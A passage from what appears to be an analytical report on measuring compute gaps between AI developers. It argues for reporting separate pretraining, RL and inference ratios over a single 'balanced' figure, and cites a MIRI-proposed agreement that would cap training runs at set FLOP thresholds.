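A single gap is most useful when the stage ratios are similar, because the exchange rates then hardly matter. If the leader has ten times the pretraining compute and ten times the RL compute, the balanced gap is ten at any value of *r*. If the ratios are 3 and 100, the balanced gap is about 4 when *r* is 0.1 and about 17 when *r* is 1. When the ratios differ this much, reporting both is more informative than reporting any single figure between them.

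Separate ratios are also better when a question concerns only one stage. If DeepSeek's results are typical, pretraining compute matters most for a test of factual knowledge. Total inference volume may matter more than a further gain in capability to a company choosing a supplier for millions of routine requests. A single number is also misleading for tasks where scores are already near the maximum, or tasks that the follower's model never solves, because the exchange rates do not apply there.

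If rules set a separate compute limit for each stage, an inspector can apply them without knowing how many FLOP of pretraining one FLOP of RL is worth. Ruiloba Portilla describes an international agreement of this kind, proposed by MIRI, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³, and require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²². Whoever sets the limits still has to judge the exchange rate, but can revise one limit without recalculating the other.

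For the follower that uses 8 / 1.5 / 0.5, a complete report would list the leader as using 6 times as much pretraining compute, 17 times as much RL compute and the same number of tokens per task, on 20 to 50 times as many tasks. An analyst who also wants a single figure could add that the gap is a factor of about 8 in units of balanced training, or 7 to 10 for values of *r* from 0.1 to 1. These figures don't account for distillation or for errors in the ratios.
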